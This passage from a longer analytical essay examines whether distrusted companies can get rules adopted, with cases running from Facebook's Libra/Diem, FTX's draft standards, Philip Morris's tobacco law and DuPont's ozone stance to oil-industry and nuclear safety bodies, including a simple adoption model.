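The association spent the next year and a half removing features that regulators disliked. According to Ledger Insights' *David Marcus alleges Janet Yellen nixed Libra/Diem stablecoin*, it dropped the basket of currencies, agreed to let only approved parties help run the network, and agreed to keep the coin out of decentralized finance, where software replaces banks and exchanges. It also banned anonymous transactions and changed the name to Diem. After seeking approval in Switzerland for almost two years, it moved to the United States in May 2021.

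On June 24, 2021, Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen discussed over breakfast whether to let Diem go ahead, according to a Financial Times story excerpted by the blogger Skinner (2022). David Marcus, who had co-founded the project at Facebook, later said he had heard that Powell was ready to allow a limited launch, but that Yellen told Powell it would be "political suicide" and that she wouldn't back him. By Marcus's account, the Fed's general counsel then told the participating banks that the Fed couldn't stop them but was "not comfortable" with a launch. Marcus acknowledged that he wasn't in the room with Powell and Yellen, and that readers should treat the story with caution.

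Diem gave up in January 2022 and sold its assets to Silvergate, a California bank, for $182 million, according to DW. In *Statement by Diem CEO Stuart Levey*, Levey (2022) said a senior US regulator had called Diem the best-designed stablecoin project the government had seen. He wrote that regulators had given positive feedback on the design but had made clear that the project "could not move ahead".

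If these accounts are accurate, Diem is close to the case where $r$ is so large that the quality of the text no longer matters. ChainCatcher reports that one person quoted in the Financial Times story, which drew on about 30 interviews, said Diem's team had spent years fixing its flaws but "could never fix the link to Facebook".

However, Marcus and Levey both had reason to blame politics instead of their own design. Levey also wrote that a November 2021 report by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets had validated many of Diem's core features. But the same report recommended limiting ties between stablecoin issuers and commercial companies, a substantive objection to Diem that would also have applied to a retailer or phone maker with an excellent reputation.

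### Facebook or private money?

Officials raised several objections to Libra at once, and only some of them depended on Facebook's record.

| Objection | Would it apply to another proposer? |
| --- | --- |
| Facebook had broken its promises about privacy | Only to one with a similar record |
| More than 2 billion users could make the currency too big to fail | To any company that large |
| Nobody had explained how it would keep criminals out | To anyone, until they explained it |
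| A global private currency could weaken governments' control of money | To any global stablecoin |

European governments relied mostly on the last two. Fortune (2019) reported that France and Germany were preparing to ban Libra. In December 2019, EU finance ministers adopted the Council of the European Union's *Joint Council and Commission statement on "stablecoins"* (2019), which says that no global stablecoin should operate in the EU until officials have identified and addressed the risks. The statement never mentions Facebook, but officials who distrust a company can write a general rule with that company in mind, and Libra was clearly the reason for this one. Still, the concern about monetary sovereignty would make sense even if Facebook had never mishandled anyone's data.

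In 2025 the US Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which allows private companies to issue stablecoins, with the Senate voting 68 to 30 in favor. So by then Congress had no general objection to private digital money, at least if it was tied to the dollar and subject to rules on reserves and money laundering.

Congress restricted stablecoin issuance by companies like Facebook, which had by then renamed itself Meta. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a publicly traded company outside finance can issue a stablecoin only if the Treasury secretary and the chairs of the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation unanimously find that it poses no risk to the banking or financial system. Privately held companies outside finance don't need this approval. According to Mondaq, a competing House bill had no such limit, so even supporters of stablecoins disagreed about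 it.

This restriction covers thousands of companies that nobody has boycotted, which suggests that many legislators objected more to combining commerce and money than to Facebook in particular. A large, admired retailer would probably also have struggled with Libra in 2019. The comparison is loose, though, because six years had passed, the stablecoin industry had grown, and a different Congress was in office.

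The approval process may also make a bad reputation more damaging. An application can succeed only if all three officials publicly vouch for the company, so any one of them can block it. If Marcus's story about Yellen is true, one reluctant official was enough to stop Diem even without such a rule.

Facebook's reputation explains the failure of Diem better than that of Libra. The 2019 version had enough gaps and posed a large enough threat to central banks that regulators would probably have stopped it whoever proposed it. By 2021 the association had fixed many of those problems, and the remaining ones were Facebook's size, commercial business and reputation. No company of the same size with a clean record proposed the same design, so there is no way to tell how much of the refusal was due to Facebook's reputation.

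### Facebook's paper on content regulation

In February 2020, during the Libra dispute, Facebook published a white paper on how governments might regulate harmful content online. Facebook's announcement, *Charting a Way Forward on Online Content Regulation* (2020), repeated Zuckerberg's argument that people use dozens of services with different policies, so "we need a more standardized approach". The white paper proposed a new model for platforms' legal liability and a new type of regulator. Facebook released it as Zuckerberg visited Brussels to meet senior EU officials.

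After meeting Zuckerberg, Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner for the internal market, told reporters that the paper contained "interesting things, but it's not enough", according to a Wall Street Journal report that The Verge Today quotes. He thought it gave platforms too little responsibility. Breton judged the paper very quickly, but he was still objecting to its content. A regulator who wants platforms to accept more liability would object to the same proposal from a well-liked company.

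Chris Pedigo, a lobbyist for a trade group of online publishers, objected more directly to the source. In *Want to clean up Facebook?*, Pedigo (2020) answered "Don't listen to Menlo Park", referring to Facebook's headquarters in California. Publishers compete with Facebook for advertising, so he wasn't neutral either.

Douek (2020), in *Facebook's White Paper on the Future of Online Content Regulation*, called the company's white paper thoughtful and said it raised serious questions that regulators needed to address. She had no illusions about why Facebook wanted regulation, but thought some of the difficulties it described were real. A writer for Just Security worried that people might dismiss Facebook's ideas out of hand because they had so little goodwill toward the company. The writer thought this would be a mistake, since anyone designing an institution should expect some participants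 to be untrustworthy.

That argument works well for rules that someone else will enforce, because officials don't have to believe a platform's promises if an independent regulator can inspect it and fine it. It works less well for deciding what the rules should cover, because a company can leave its worst problem out of a paper and nobody outside may notice. Breton could get around this by taking what was useful from the paper and writing the law himself, and he owed Facebook no credit.

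### Bankman-Fried's standards before the collapse

Facebook already had a bad reputation when it came to Washington. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had a very good reputation there, then lost it within days. His case shows more clearly than Facebook's how a change in reputation affects the way people receive an unchanged proposal.

Bankman-Fried had the access to legislators that boycotted companies tend to lose. He testified before the House Financial Services Committee at its invitation (*Testimony of Sam Bankman-Fried*, 2021), and two months later he testified before the Senate Agriculture Committee. By October 2022 he was the country's fourth-biggest political donor, according to Blockworks' *Sam Bankman-Fried Backtracks on Crypto Regulatory Framework*.

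On October 19, 2022, Bankman-Fried published "Possible Digital Asset Industry Standards", a draft set of rules for cryptocurrency companies to follow until Congress passed a full set of its own. The rules covered hacks, the listing of new assets, consumer protection, stablecoins and decentralized finance. Customers would take quizzes to show that they understood what they were buying. Companies would use blocklists to stop transfers to people under US sanctions. In *Draft of Digital Asset Industry Standards*, he wrote that neither he nor FTX was sure the draft was right, and he invited industry groups to revise it and publish their own version.

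Much of the industry revolted anyway. One critic called it "unbecoming" to suggest that the industry should respect the Treasury office that enforces sanctions, since many people in cryptocurrency think no government should be able to block a payment. The Defiant's *SBF's Industry Standards Would Be Onerous for DeFi* argued that small start-ups in decentralized finance couldn't afford to comply. FTX could afford to, and it competed with them for traders, so Bankman-Fried's rules looked like a way to raise rivals' costs. Within about a week, he was refining some of the proposals and retreating from others.

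All of this happened while FTX still seemed successful. The critics may have resented Bankman-Fried's influence in Washington, but they didn't know he was a fraud. They objected to what the rules said and whom they would hurt. The standards were already in trouble before his disgrace, though an observer looking back from December 2022 might easily have blamed it for their failure.

### The bill he supported

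Bankman-Fried also backed the Digital Commodities Consumer Protection Act, which Senators Debbie Stabenow and John Boozman, the leaders of the Agriculture Committee, had introduced in August 2022. The bill would have given the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures markets, authority over trading in digital commodities such as Bitcoin. People in decentralized finance already disliked the bill, and his support made them more suspicious.

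In November 2022, customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, and the exchange went bankrupt. It had been passing their deposits to Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

Stabenow and Boozman said they still wanted to pass the bill, and their committee held a hearing on the collapse in December. But the bill expired without a vote when that Congress ended in January 2023. It isn't clear that FTX was the reason. The senators had introduced the bill only five months earlier, in an election year, and most bills never get out of committee. The collapse also gave Congress a new argument for regulating exchanges. But any senator who voted for the bill would have had to explain why they were supporting "the FTX bill", and waiting for the next Congress had little downside.

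Politicians were certainly eager to distance themselves from Bankman-Fried's money, but they also had a legal reason to return it, because anyone who kept it might have been keeping the proceeds of a crime. According to the newsletter writer Molly White, the government was still negotiating in 2024 over the return of donations that Bankman-Fried had made, or that the FTX executive Nishad Singh had made on his behalf. The legal pressure makes these refunds hard to compare with the ones McDonnell and Werner counted.

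### What the fraud discredited

The fraud had no bearing on the merits of some of Bankman-Fried's proposals. Researchers could test whether quizzes help customers understand risky investments, and they wouldn't need to know who suggested the quizzes. FTX's collapse didn't make sanctions blocklists any easier or harder to evade.

The FTX case discredited the idea that exchanges could protect customers by setting shared standards and vouching for their own compliance. Sam Bankman-Fried was misusing FTX customers' deposits when he published the draft's section on consumer protection. Nobody could have learned this by reading the section. To detect it, a voluntary standard would have needed an outside auditor with access to FTX's accounts.

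The fraud made one part of the Senate bill look better, because the bill would have required exchanges to keep customers' property separate from their own, the rule FTX most needed and broke. It is doubtful that this would have saved many of FTX's customers, since the exchange that lost most of the money was based in the Bahamas and didn't officially serve Americans. Still, the collapse gave legislators a reason to support that provision, but also a reason not to be seen supporting the bill.

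Legislators had good reason to recheck any wording they had accepted on Bankman-Fried's advice. They had relied on him partly because he seemed to understand the industry better than they did, and they could trust his advice much less once they knew what he had been hiding. This was a reason to review particular clauses, with help from people who had no stake in FTX, but not to abandon the idea of giving the CFTC authority over these markets. In July 2025 the House passed a different bill built around that idea, the CLARITY Act.

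## Distrusted companies whose standards were adopted

On May 22, 2009, a US appeals court upheld a ruling that Philip Morris and other cigarette makers had knowingly deceived the public. Three weeks later, Congress passed a tobacco law that Philip Morris had spent years lobbying for. Two decades earlier, governments agreed to limit the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. DuPont, the largest maker of these chemicals, supported the agreement after fighting limits on them for over ten years.

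Failures like Libra and FTX's draft standards give a one-sided picture, because anyone who collects only the failed proposals of disliked companies will find a bad reputation in every case.

### What Philip Morris wanted

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over cigarettes in 1996, on the grounds that they deliver nicotine, a drug. Philip Morris and four other manufacturers sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given the agency that power. *Thank You for Regulating* (Barker, 2009) reports that Philip Morris had already decided, in February 2000, to pursue FDA regulation. The decision confused both supporters and opponents, and a competitor's lobbyist called the company's positions "nuts".

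*Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (McDaniel and Malone, 2005) uses about 3,000 internal documents, made public after a 1998 legal settlement with 46 states, to explain why the company sought regulation. In March 2001 Steve Parrish, a senior vice president, told the board that supporting regulation was part of a plan to make people see Philip Morris as a normal, legitimate corporation. The company's polling that month found that 50% of adults viewed it unfavorably, but only 35% did once they knew it supported FDA regulation. Executives also thought some regulation was coming anyway and that the Republican Congress of 2001 would write milder rules than a Democratic one.

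Philip Morris also tested what to say in public. People in 12 focus groups found business reasons for its change of mind more believable than moral ones, so it built its message largely around stable and predictable rules. A distrusted company is probably better off admitting to some self-interest than claiming to have none. But Philip Morris's public white paper didn't mention one of its main conditions, that Congress keep a clause in a 1965 law that courts had interpreted as blocking some lawsuits against cigarette makers. An adopter who assumed the company had disclosed all its business reasons would have missed an important one.

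In 2001 the company backed two Republican bills, one by Representative Tom Davis and the other by Senator Bill Frist. It tried to hide its support so that it wouldn't seem to be dictating to Congress. Parrish told the Washington Post that the company had "significant problems" with the Davis bill, while its public relations firm appears to have prepared talking points for Davis to use in recruiting co-sponsors. When a company lawyer admitted to a trade publication that the company preferred the two bills, an executive at the public relations firm wrote to him, "I would still not concede the obvious". Both bills failed.

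### Kennedy's version

In June 2001 the company's chief lobbyist, John Scruggs, recommended negotiating with Edward Kennedy, a Democratic senator. One of Kennedy's aides had reportedly pointed out that Kennedy could win public health groups' support and fend off other Democrats' amendments.

Kennedy and Mike DeWine, a Republican, introduced a compromise in 2004. It was the first FDA bill supported by both Philip Morris and several leading health groups: the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, the American Cancer Society, the American Heart Association and the American Lung Association. It still took five years to pass. The Senate attached the text to a larger bill that year, but *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products* (Redhead and Feder, 2004) reports that negotiators from the two chambers rejected it in October. In July 2008 the House passed a similar bill by 326 to 102, according to the Congressional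 Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products*, but the Senate never took it up.

In April 2009 the House voted 298 to 112 for a version of the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act by Representative Henry Waxman, a Democrat. Kennedy was the main sponsor in the Senate. President Barack Obama signed the act on June 22. *Tobacco law a long-awaited victory for public health* (Krisberg, 2009) describes the relief of health workers.

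The health groups had obtained much of what Philip Morris originally refused. The table compares the company's 2001 positions with the law. Details of the law come from the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009), which analyzed the bill two weeks before it passed, and from *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009).

| Issue | Philip Morris in 2001 | The 2009 law |
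| --- | --- | --- |
| Warnings on packs | Text only, on 25% of the pack | Large graphic warnings, front and back |
| Words like "light" | Keep them | Not without FDA approval |
| Products sold as less risky | Judge them by the benefit to individual smokers | They must also benefit the population as a whole |
| Changes to ingredients | None that spoil the taste | Any that protect public health, short of removing all nicotine |
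| Federal preemption (power to override state law) on advertising | Keep it | Repeal |

The law left Philip Morris with some valuable protections. The FDA can't ban cigarettes, most products already on sale in February 2007 don't need its approval, and states can't set their own product standards except for fire safety. The law banned fruit and candy flavors in cigarettes but exempted menthol cigarettes, which made up more than a quarter of the US market. According to the Congressional Research Service, many people saw the menthol exemption as a concession to win the company's support.

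Philip Morris's reputation therefore didn't stop the law, but it may have made the terms worse for the company. Philip Morris needed allies who could vouch for the text, and those allies wanted concessions in return. The Democrats' later election victories don't explain these concessions very well because, as Glantz and colleagues point out, the two sides had negotiated the basic terms several years earlier, when Republicans seemed likely to stay in power.

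McDaniel and Malone couldn't explain why Philip Morris conceded, since they had only 115 of its documents from 2003 and none from 2004. They thought the company had probably endorsed the 2004 bill knowing it would fail. That is hard to reconcile with its support for the same approach until it passed in 2009.

### Divided rivals and divided health groups

R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard opposed the bill. Together they had about 38% of the market, while Philip Morris had half, and they feared that tight limits on advertising would make it hard to win customers from Marlboro, Philip Morris's leading brand. NBC News' *Cigarette makers split as tobacco wars resume* reported in 2007 that some people called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". A Reynolds spokesman told Convenience Store News, in *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*, that Congress hadn't passed anything so anti-competitive in decades.

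The accusation was that Philip Morris was raising its rivals' costs, and it was probably fair. But a law binds companies whether or not they agree to it, so the rivals couldn't block it by refusing to sign, as they could have with a voluntary standard. A Philip Morris lawyer told a member of Congress that their opposition would even help, by keeping people from seeing the effort as "pro-tobacco".

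Health experts disagreed about the bill. In 2007 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, recommended broad FDA authority over tobacco, and the former FDA commissioner David Kessler endorsed the bill. The commissioner at the time, Andrew von Eschenbach, warned that FDA regulation might make people think cigarettes were safe. In Philip Morris's own polling, 63% of Americans agreed that it would. Michael Siegel of Boston University complained that the bill's supporters never estimated how many lives it would save.

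Some of the critics objected to the bill's text. PR Watch's *Philip Morris/Tobacco-Free Kids FDA Bill Resurfaces* quotes Joel Nitzkin of the American Association of Public Health Physicians, who liked the idea at first but was "horrified" after reading all 160 pages. Nitzkin thought the bill protected existing cigarettes and made it harder to introduce less harmful products, which would be a problem whoever had proposed it. Barker, then a law student, put more weight on who was behind the bill and advised Congress to wait until it could pass a law without heavy industry influence, though that could have taken a very long time.

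The health groups that supported the bill kept their distance from Philip Morris. When one of its executives said that the company had "partnered" with them, they sent a letter demanding that it stop using the word. Obama presented the law as a step in a long fight against the tobacco companies. The Washington Times (2009) quoted a spokesman for Altria, Philip Morris's parent company, as replying, "It's important to remember we supported this". Politicians could vote for a law that Philip Morris wanted while campaigning against the company. Visa and Mastercard could not distance themselves from Facebook in the same way while backing Libra, because joining the Libra association publicly linked them to Facebook.

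### Whom the tobacco law favored

Glantz and colleagues thought even a perfect law would have benefited Philip Morris, because regulation tends to preserve the status quo and Philip Morris was the market leader. In *Big Tobacco Could See Big Benefits in FDA Regulations*, Citigroup analyst Adam Spielman expected the law to give the industry "greater legitimacy". Other observers thought it might force out small companies that were cutting into the profits of the big ones, including Reynolds, which had fought the law.

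All of these judgments date from the law's first two months, so they are predictions. The health groups' gains also depended on what the FDA did next. In 2010 it reissued its 1996 rule on marketing to young people, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Final Rule Restricting the Sale and Distribution of Cigarettes*. But it withdrew its rule on graphic warnings after tobacco companies challenged the warnings in court.

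### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, nontoxic chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorine from CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to produce CFCs. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), the company promised to stop making them if credible research showed a significant threat, and it helped pay for that research. It also asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results and warned that 200,000 American jobs were at stake. In 1980 it helped organize a lobbying group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy.

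Greenpeace's *Du Pont*, a history hostile to the company, quotes it as saying in 1979, "No ozone depletion has ever been detected". This was poor reassurance but apparently true. Benedick, who had been the chief US negotiator, testified in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that when treaty negotiations began, thirty years of measurements had still shown no statistically meaningful loss over the middle latitudes.

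In 1985 British scientists reported that about 40% of the ozone over their Antarctic station was disappearing each spring. The next year, two DuPont scientists calculated that growing CFC production would significantly deplete the ozone layer in almost every scenario they tested. Senior management agreed that production should stay at its existing level. In September 1986 DuPont announced that it supported international limits, after letting the industry's Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy announce its own support. Letting the Alliance go first may have made the new position look less like one company's maneuver.

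DuPont had commercial reasons too. The main CFCs weren't very profitable, and their price had not risen in real terms for more than a decade. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large companies had the skill and capital to make them. But customers wouldn't pay that much while they could still buy CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe think this opportunity, combined with the political shock of the ozone hole and the threat of stricter US rules, explains the change.

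DuPont officials said they had followed the science. One told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week in 1988 when the company decided to stop making CFCs. That may be true, but DuPont had understood the commercial implications since 1986. Years later, a DuPont manager told MIT Sloan Management Review, in *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, that companies in this industry make their money at the beginning and end of a product's life.

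European chemical companies suspected that DuPont had made a breakthrough on substitutes and that it wanted a treaty to create a market for them. They had good reason to wonder, but they probably overestimated DuPont's lead. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) reports that DuPont had spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s but did not revive the program until 1986. In 1989, DuPont planned to start commercial production of one important substitute by the end of 1990, only months before its British rival ICI.

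The Europeans also had their own interests. The United States had restricted CFCs in aerosols in the 1970s, but European companies still had that business to lose. Benedick recalled that their executives often served on official delegations, and that the American negotiators once came across an official European instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer. Distrust of DuPont was only one reason for Europe's resistance, and perhaps not the main one.

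The Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in September 1987, required a 50% cut in CFC production by the end of the century. DuPont had first suggested only a freeze, but it preferred the cut to the faster phase-out it expected under US law. In March 1988 an international scientific review, the Ozone Trends Panel, reported that ozone had already declined over the northern hemisphere. Within a week DuPont decided to stop making CFCs, and in 1990 governments agreed to end production by 2000.

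DuPont didn't get everything it hoped for. Congress taxed the windfall profits from scarce CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes that DuPont had counted on to meet as much as 40% of future demand. Electronics companies, its most profitable remaining customers, switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning their circuit boards. But *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018) credits the treaty with halting 99% of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals.

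### What independent science contributed

Benedick calls science the "indispensable element" in the treaty's success. Maxwell and Briscoe give more credit to politics and profit, and note that scientists still hadn't agreed on the cause of the ozone hole when governments signed. Separating the original treaty from its later revisions makes both views easier to accept.

Nobody had proved the danger by 1987, but about 150 scientists of various nationalities had spent more than a year on a joint assessment of it, which officials who distrusted DuPont could consult instead. Firm evidence came in 1988, and governments later expanded the treaty from 8 chemicals to more than 90. Science therefore seems to have helped start the treaty and done much more to strengthen it.

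DuPont itself provided information about whether a phase-out was feasible. When it announced its phase-out, Lee Thomas, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, called this an "unmistakable signal" that substitutes could soon be available. Arco had given California's regulator the same kind of evidence with its cleaner gasoline.

Industry paid for some of the science. Benedick said in a 2001 address that when the British government stopped funding its ozone researchers in Antarctica in 1985, the US Chemical Manufacturers Association paid for the work. A DuPont scientist also served on the Ozone Trends Panel. But so many governments and institutions took part in the research that no single company could have controlled its conclusions.

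The Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men, so the harm from tobacco was not in doubt. The evidence on remedies was much weaker, such as whether removing one toxin from cigarettes would make smokers healthier, and Philip Morris tried to influence the science on that question. When the Institute of Medicine set up a committee on reduced-harm products in 1999, the company began working with lawyers and consultants on ways to get involved, according to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke* (2013).

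### Comparing the two cases

| | Tobacco law | Ozone treaty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent evidence of harm | Conclusive for decades | A credible theory in 1987, firm evidence in 1988 |
| Other sponsors | Four major health groups, Kennedy, Waxman | The US government, environmental groups |
| Government authorship | Partial: Congress wrote it after talks with both sides | Mostly: diplomats wrote it, some with companies at their side |
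| Outside enforcement | FDA inspections every two years, paid for by the industry | National limits on production, with regular expert reviews |
| Visible cost to the company | Moderate: lost labels and advertising | High: an entire product line |

The cost to the company probably explains the least about why these standards were adopted. DuPont gave up a product but expected to earn more from its replacements, and Philip Morris accepted advertising limits that its competitors expected would hurt them more than Philip Morris. Rivals correctly assumed that both companies hoped to profit.

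Government authorship and outside enforcement look more important, because they meant that nobody had to trust the company much. The government had a smaller role in writing the tobacco bill. PR Watch, which is critical of corporate lobbying, says the bill came from years of negotiation between Philip Morris and just one health group, the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. Bankman-Fried's draft standards had neither government authors nor an outside enforcer. The Senate bill he supported had both, as well as influential sponsors, but it expired without a vote, so these conditions don't guarantee success.

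These two cases disprove the claim that a bad reputation always prevents a standard from being adopted. They don't show how often distrusted companies succeed, because anyone looking for counterexamples would pick these two for their success. They also don't show which of the five conditions mattered, since both cases had all of them to some degree.

Each company was also the largest in its industry and feared something worse if it kept resisting. Congress and the treaty's negotiators may have valued the companies mainly as powerful opponents who had stopped fighting, which would not have required trusting them. A distrusted company with less power to obstruct might get much less for its support.

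Distrust of a company could also have delayed standards that were eventually adopted. If a trusted company had backed the tobacco bill, Congress might have passed it in 2004 instead of 2009.

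## Moving a standard out of its proposer's hands

DuPont and Philip Morris had governments to write and enforce the rules they wanted, so nobody had to rely much on the companies' word. A proposer without a government behind it needs another way to give up some control of a standard. It can give the standard to a neutral host, a body outside its control that owns, edits or enforces the text. It can also recruit independent sponsors, pay for outside verification, or follow the rule itself before asking others to. These remedies address different suspicions, and a proposer can easily choose one that doesn't address the suspicion it faces.

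### What each remedy can fix

A neutral host answers the fear that the proposer will change the terms once everyone depends on them. In the earlier illustration, an adopter gained $10q - 4$ on average by adopting a standard, where $q$ is the probability that the standard is good. Suppose there is also a probability $h$ that the proposer later rewrites the standard in its own favor, which would cost the adopter $L$. The adopter then accepts only if

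$$10q - 4 - hL > 0$$

If an adopter distrusts a company but doesn't suspect it of selecting bad standards, $q$ might be 0.56, so the standard is worth 1.6 before counting the risk of a rewrite. With $L = 6$ and $h = 0.3$, that risk subtracts 1.8 and the adopter refuses. If a host reduces $h$ to 0.1, the risk subtracts only 0.6 and the adopter accepts. But if $q$ is 0.33 because the adopter suspects hostile selection, adopting the standard loses 0.7 even with no risk of a rewrite. A host can't fix that unless it also reviews the text. Apache objected to Microsoft's license for Sender ID, not to the technology, so it could offer to accept the standard if a nonprofit held the patents.

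Moving a standard to a host organization achieves little if its proposer keeps control through money, staff or votes. Hosts can also develop interests of their own.

Independent sponsors help when adopters suspect that a standard benefits only its proposer. An environmental group that endorses a company's standard risks its own reputation, and a politician can cite the group instead of the company. This doesn't work if the sponsor depends on the company's money or wants the standard for the same reasons the company does. Sponsors can also change their minds.

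Outside verification of compliance is for the suspicion that companies won't do what they promised. It fails if the inspected company can shop around for a lenient inspector, or if nothing happens after a bad result. It also can't make up for a hazard that the standard leaves out, because auditors compare a company with the standard as written. (Outside review of the text itself is a different job, and the earlier arithmetic showed that even a weak review can rescue a distrusted company's proposal.)

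A company that binds itself first shows that the rule is workable and that the company doesn't intend it only for others. But the promise requires little of a company that already complies, and it is weak if the company can quit at any time. In Denicolò's model, early compliance can even be an investment in a rule that will hurt competitors for years.

### The oil lobby as an author of safety rules

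On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and started the largest marine oil spill in US history. President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill to investigate. Its report, *Deep Water*, came out in January 2011 and criticized the American Petroleum Institute (API), among others. API is the oil industry's main lobby in Washington, and its technical committees also write many of the industry's safety standards.

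The commission concluded that API's role as "the industry's principal lobbyist and public policy advocate" had compromised its reliability in setting drilling safety standards, in a passage quoted by Oil Change International, which campaigns against fossil fuels. It thought API's standards had drifted toward what almost any company could already achieve. The Interior Department had relied on those standards when writing its own rules, so federal regulation was weakened too.

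A lobby has to keep its members happy, and some will resist a standard stricter than their current practice. A strict voluntary standard would also give regulators a good argument for a strict law. The commission's concern was therefore closer to the British competition authority's worry about Google, which was mostly about incentives. The commission didn't need to show that API had deceived anyone, as the NSA's critics believed the NSA had.

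Van Ryan's *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements* (2011), a post on API's website, quotes Erik Milito, an API director, accusing the commission of "casting doubt on an entire industry" because of one accident. That was a reasonable objection to blaming every driller for BP's mistakes, but API's conflict of interest existed before the accident.

The commission recommended that the industry create a separate safety institute, modeled on one that nuclear power companies had run for three decades. According to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*, the commission saw such self-policing as "an important supplement to government oversight," not a replacement for it.

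### How nuclear operators inspect one another

The US nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Its first president, Eugene Wilkinson, was a retired admiral who had commanded the first nuclear submarine. He knew reactors well but hadn't made his career at a power company.

About every two years, an INPO team visits each plant to watch the operators work and go through their records. Some of the inspectors are on loan from other power companies. Scientific American's *Safety First* explains that these inspectors can notice flaws the plant's own staff have overlooked, and that they also spread good practices through the industry. The team looks for excellence, which is a higher standard than legal compliance.

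INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It doesn't publish the grades, but it reveals them to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting. An executive whose plant scored poorly has to face colleagues who know that an accident there could shut down their own plants. The insurer that the power companies jointly own also considers the grades when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can close a plant that doesn't improve.

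The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much the regulator matters. INPO had criticized the plant for years without getting its owner, Philadelphia Electric, to fix the problems. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the company's board a scathing assessment of its management, and the top executives soon left. Peer pressure was too weak by itself, but once the NRC had acted, INPO could push for management changes that regulators rarely ask for.

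Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer in the decades after INPO's founding, but INPO's contribution is hard to measure because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Every US nuclear power company joined INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members as they did for Responsible Care.

The model also fit nuclear power unusually well. In 1979 most US power companies sold electricity in separate territories, so they could show a visiting engineer everything without losing customers. Oil companies, by contrast, bid against each other for drilling rights and guard their techniques. Scientific American also reports that offshore rigs vary more than the country's 104 reactors did, and that the commission thought oil companies might need an exemption from antitrust law to inspect one another.

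### A safety center inside the lobby

API's board approved a Center for Offshore Safety in March 2011, two months after the commission's report. The center would be in Houston and open to every company that drilled in deep water, according to Petroleum News' *API endorses Center for Offshore Safety* (2011). API's president, Jack Gerard, promised "independent, third-party auditing and verification" in a statement published by ISHN, a workplace safety magazine. The industry had already reviewed five other safety programs, according to the magazine.

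But the Center for Offshore Safety belonged to the American Petroleum Institute (API). SourceWatch's *Center for offshore safety* notes that API and its members paid for the center and that some industry analysts doubted it could stay objective. Its first executive director, Charlie Williams, had worked at Shell for 40 years, according to API (2012).

The more important differences between the center and INPO are that INPO doesn't lobby and that its grades have consequences. The center relied mainly on outside auditors, and it didn't rank companies in front of their rivals or affect their insurance premiums. Both organizations take industry money, since power companies pay for INPO. Williams's background isn't disqualifying, because somebody who has designed deepwater wells knows where they fail.

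API had therefore chosen verification, which addresses the suspicion that drillers ignore their own safety procedures. The commission had also worried about who writes the procedures, and a new center inside API did not address that concern.

This didn't stop the government from using API's work. In October 2010, less than six months after the explosion, federal regulators made an API guide to safety management compulsory for offshore operators. They could do this without trusting API, because they had the power to inspect rigs and fine their operators. They later let the center accredit the auditors who check compliance.

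Outside experts were less satisfied with the center. In 2016 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, repeated the call for an independent safety organization "with no advocacy role" and suggested separating the center from API to create one. Creating the center hadn't settled who should be in charge, though this isn't evidence that its audits were lenient.

### Inspections across borders

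The Chernobyl accident of 1986 gave nuclear operators outside the United States the same reason to watch one another. In 1989 operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which sends teams from member companies to review each other's plants. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, WANO moved toward reviewing each plant every four years, with a follow-up after two. It also reviews the companies that run the plants.

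A nuclear operator in France has a selfish reason to care about a reactor in China, since a meltdown there could turn French voters against nuclear power. Companies can therefore benefit from cooperating even when their governments are hostile to each other. Confidential reports make it easier for plant managers to admit problems to foreigners. Members take turns inspecting each other's plants, so the standard doesn't look like one country's attempt to police another's industry. An American inspectorate would presumably have had a much harder time getting into Soviet plants.

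These same features limit what WANO can do. It can't close a plant, and if it published its worst findings, it might lose its access. Each country's regulator has to provide the threat that the NRC provides for INPO.

China is an important test because it is building reactors so quickly. Nuclear Engineering International reports on a recent mission from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear body. Its leader, a former British chief nuclear inspector, praised China for "impressive headway" over the past decade in establishing a capable and independent regulator. That progress makes WANO's contribution harder to measure, because if Chinese plants have become safer, the cause could be the regulator, WANO, or the operators' growing experience.

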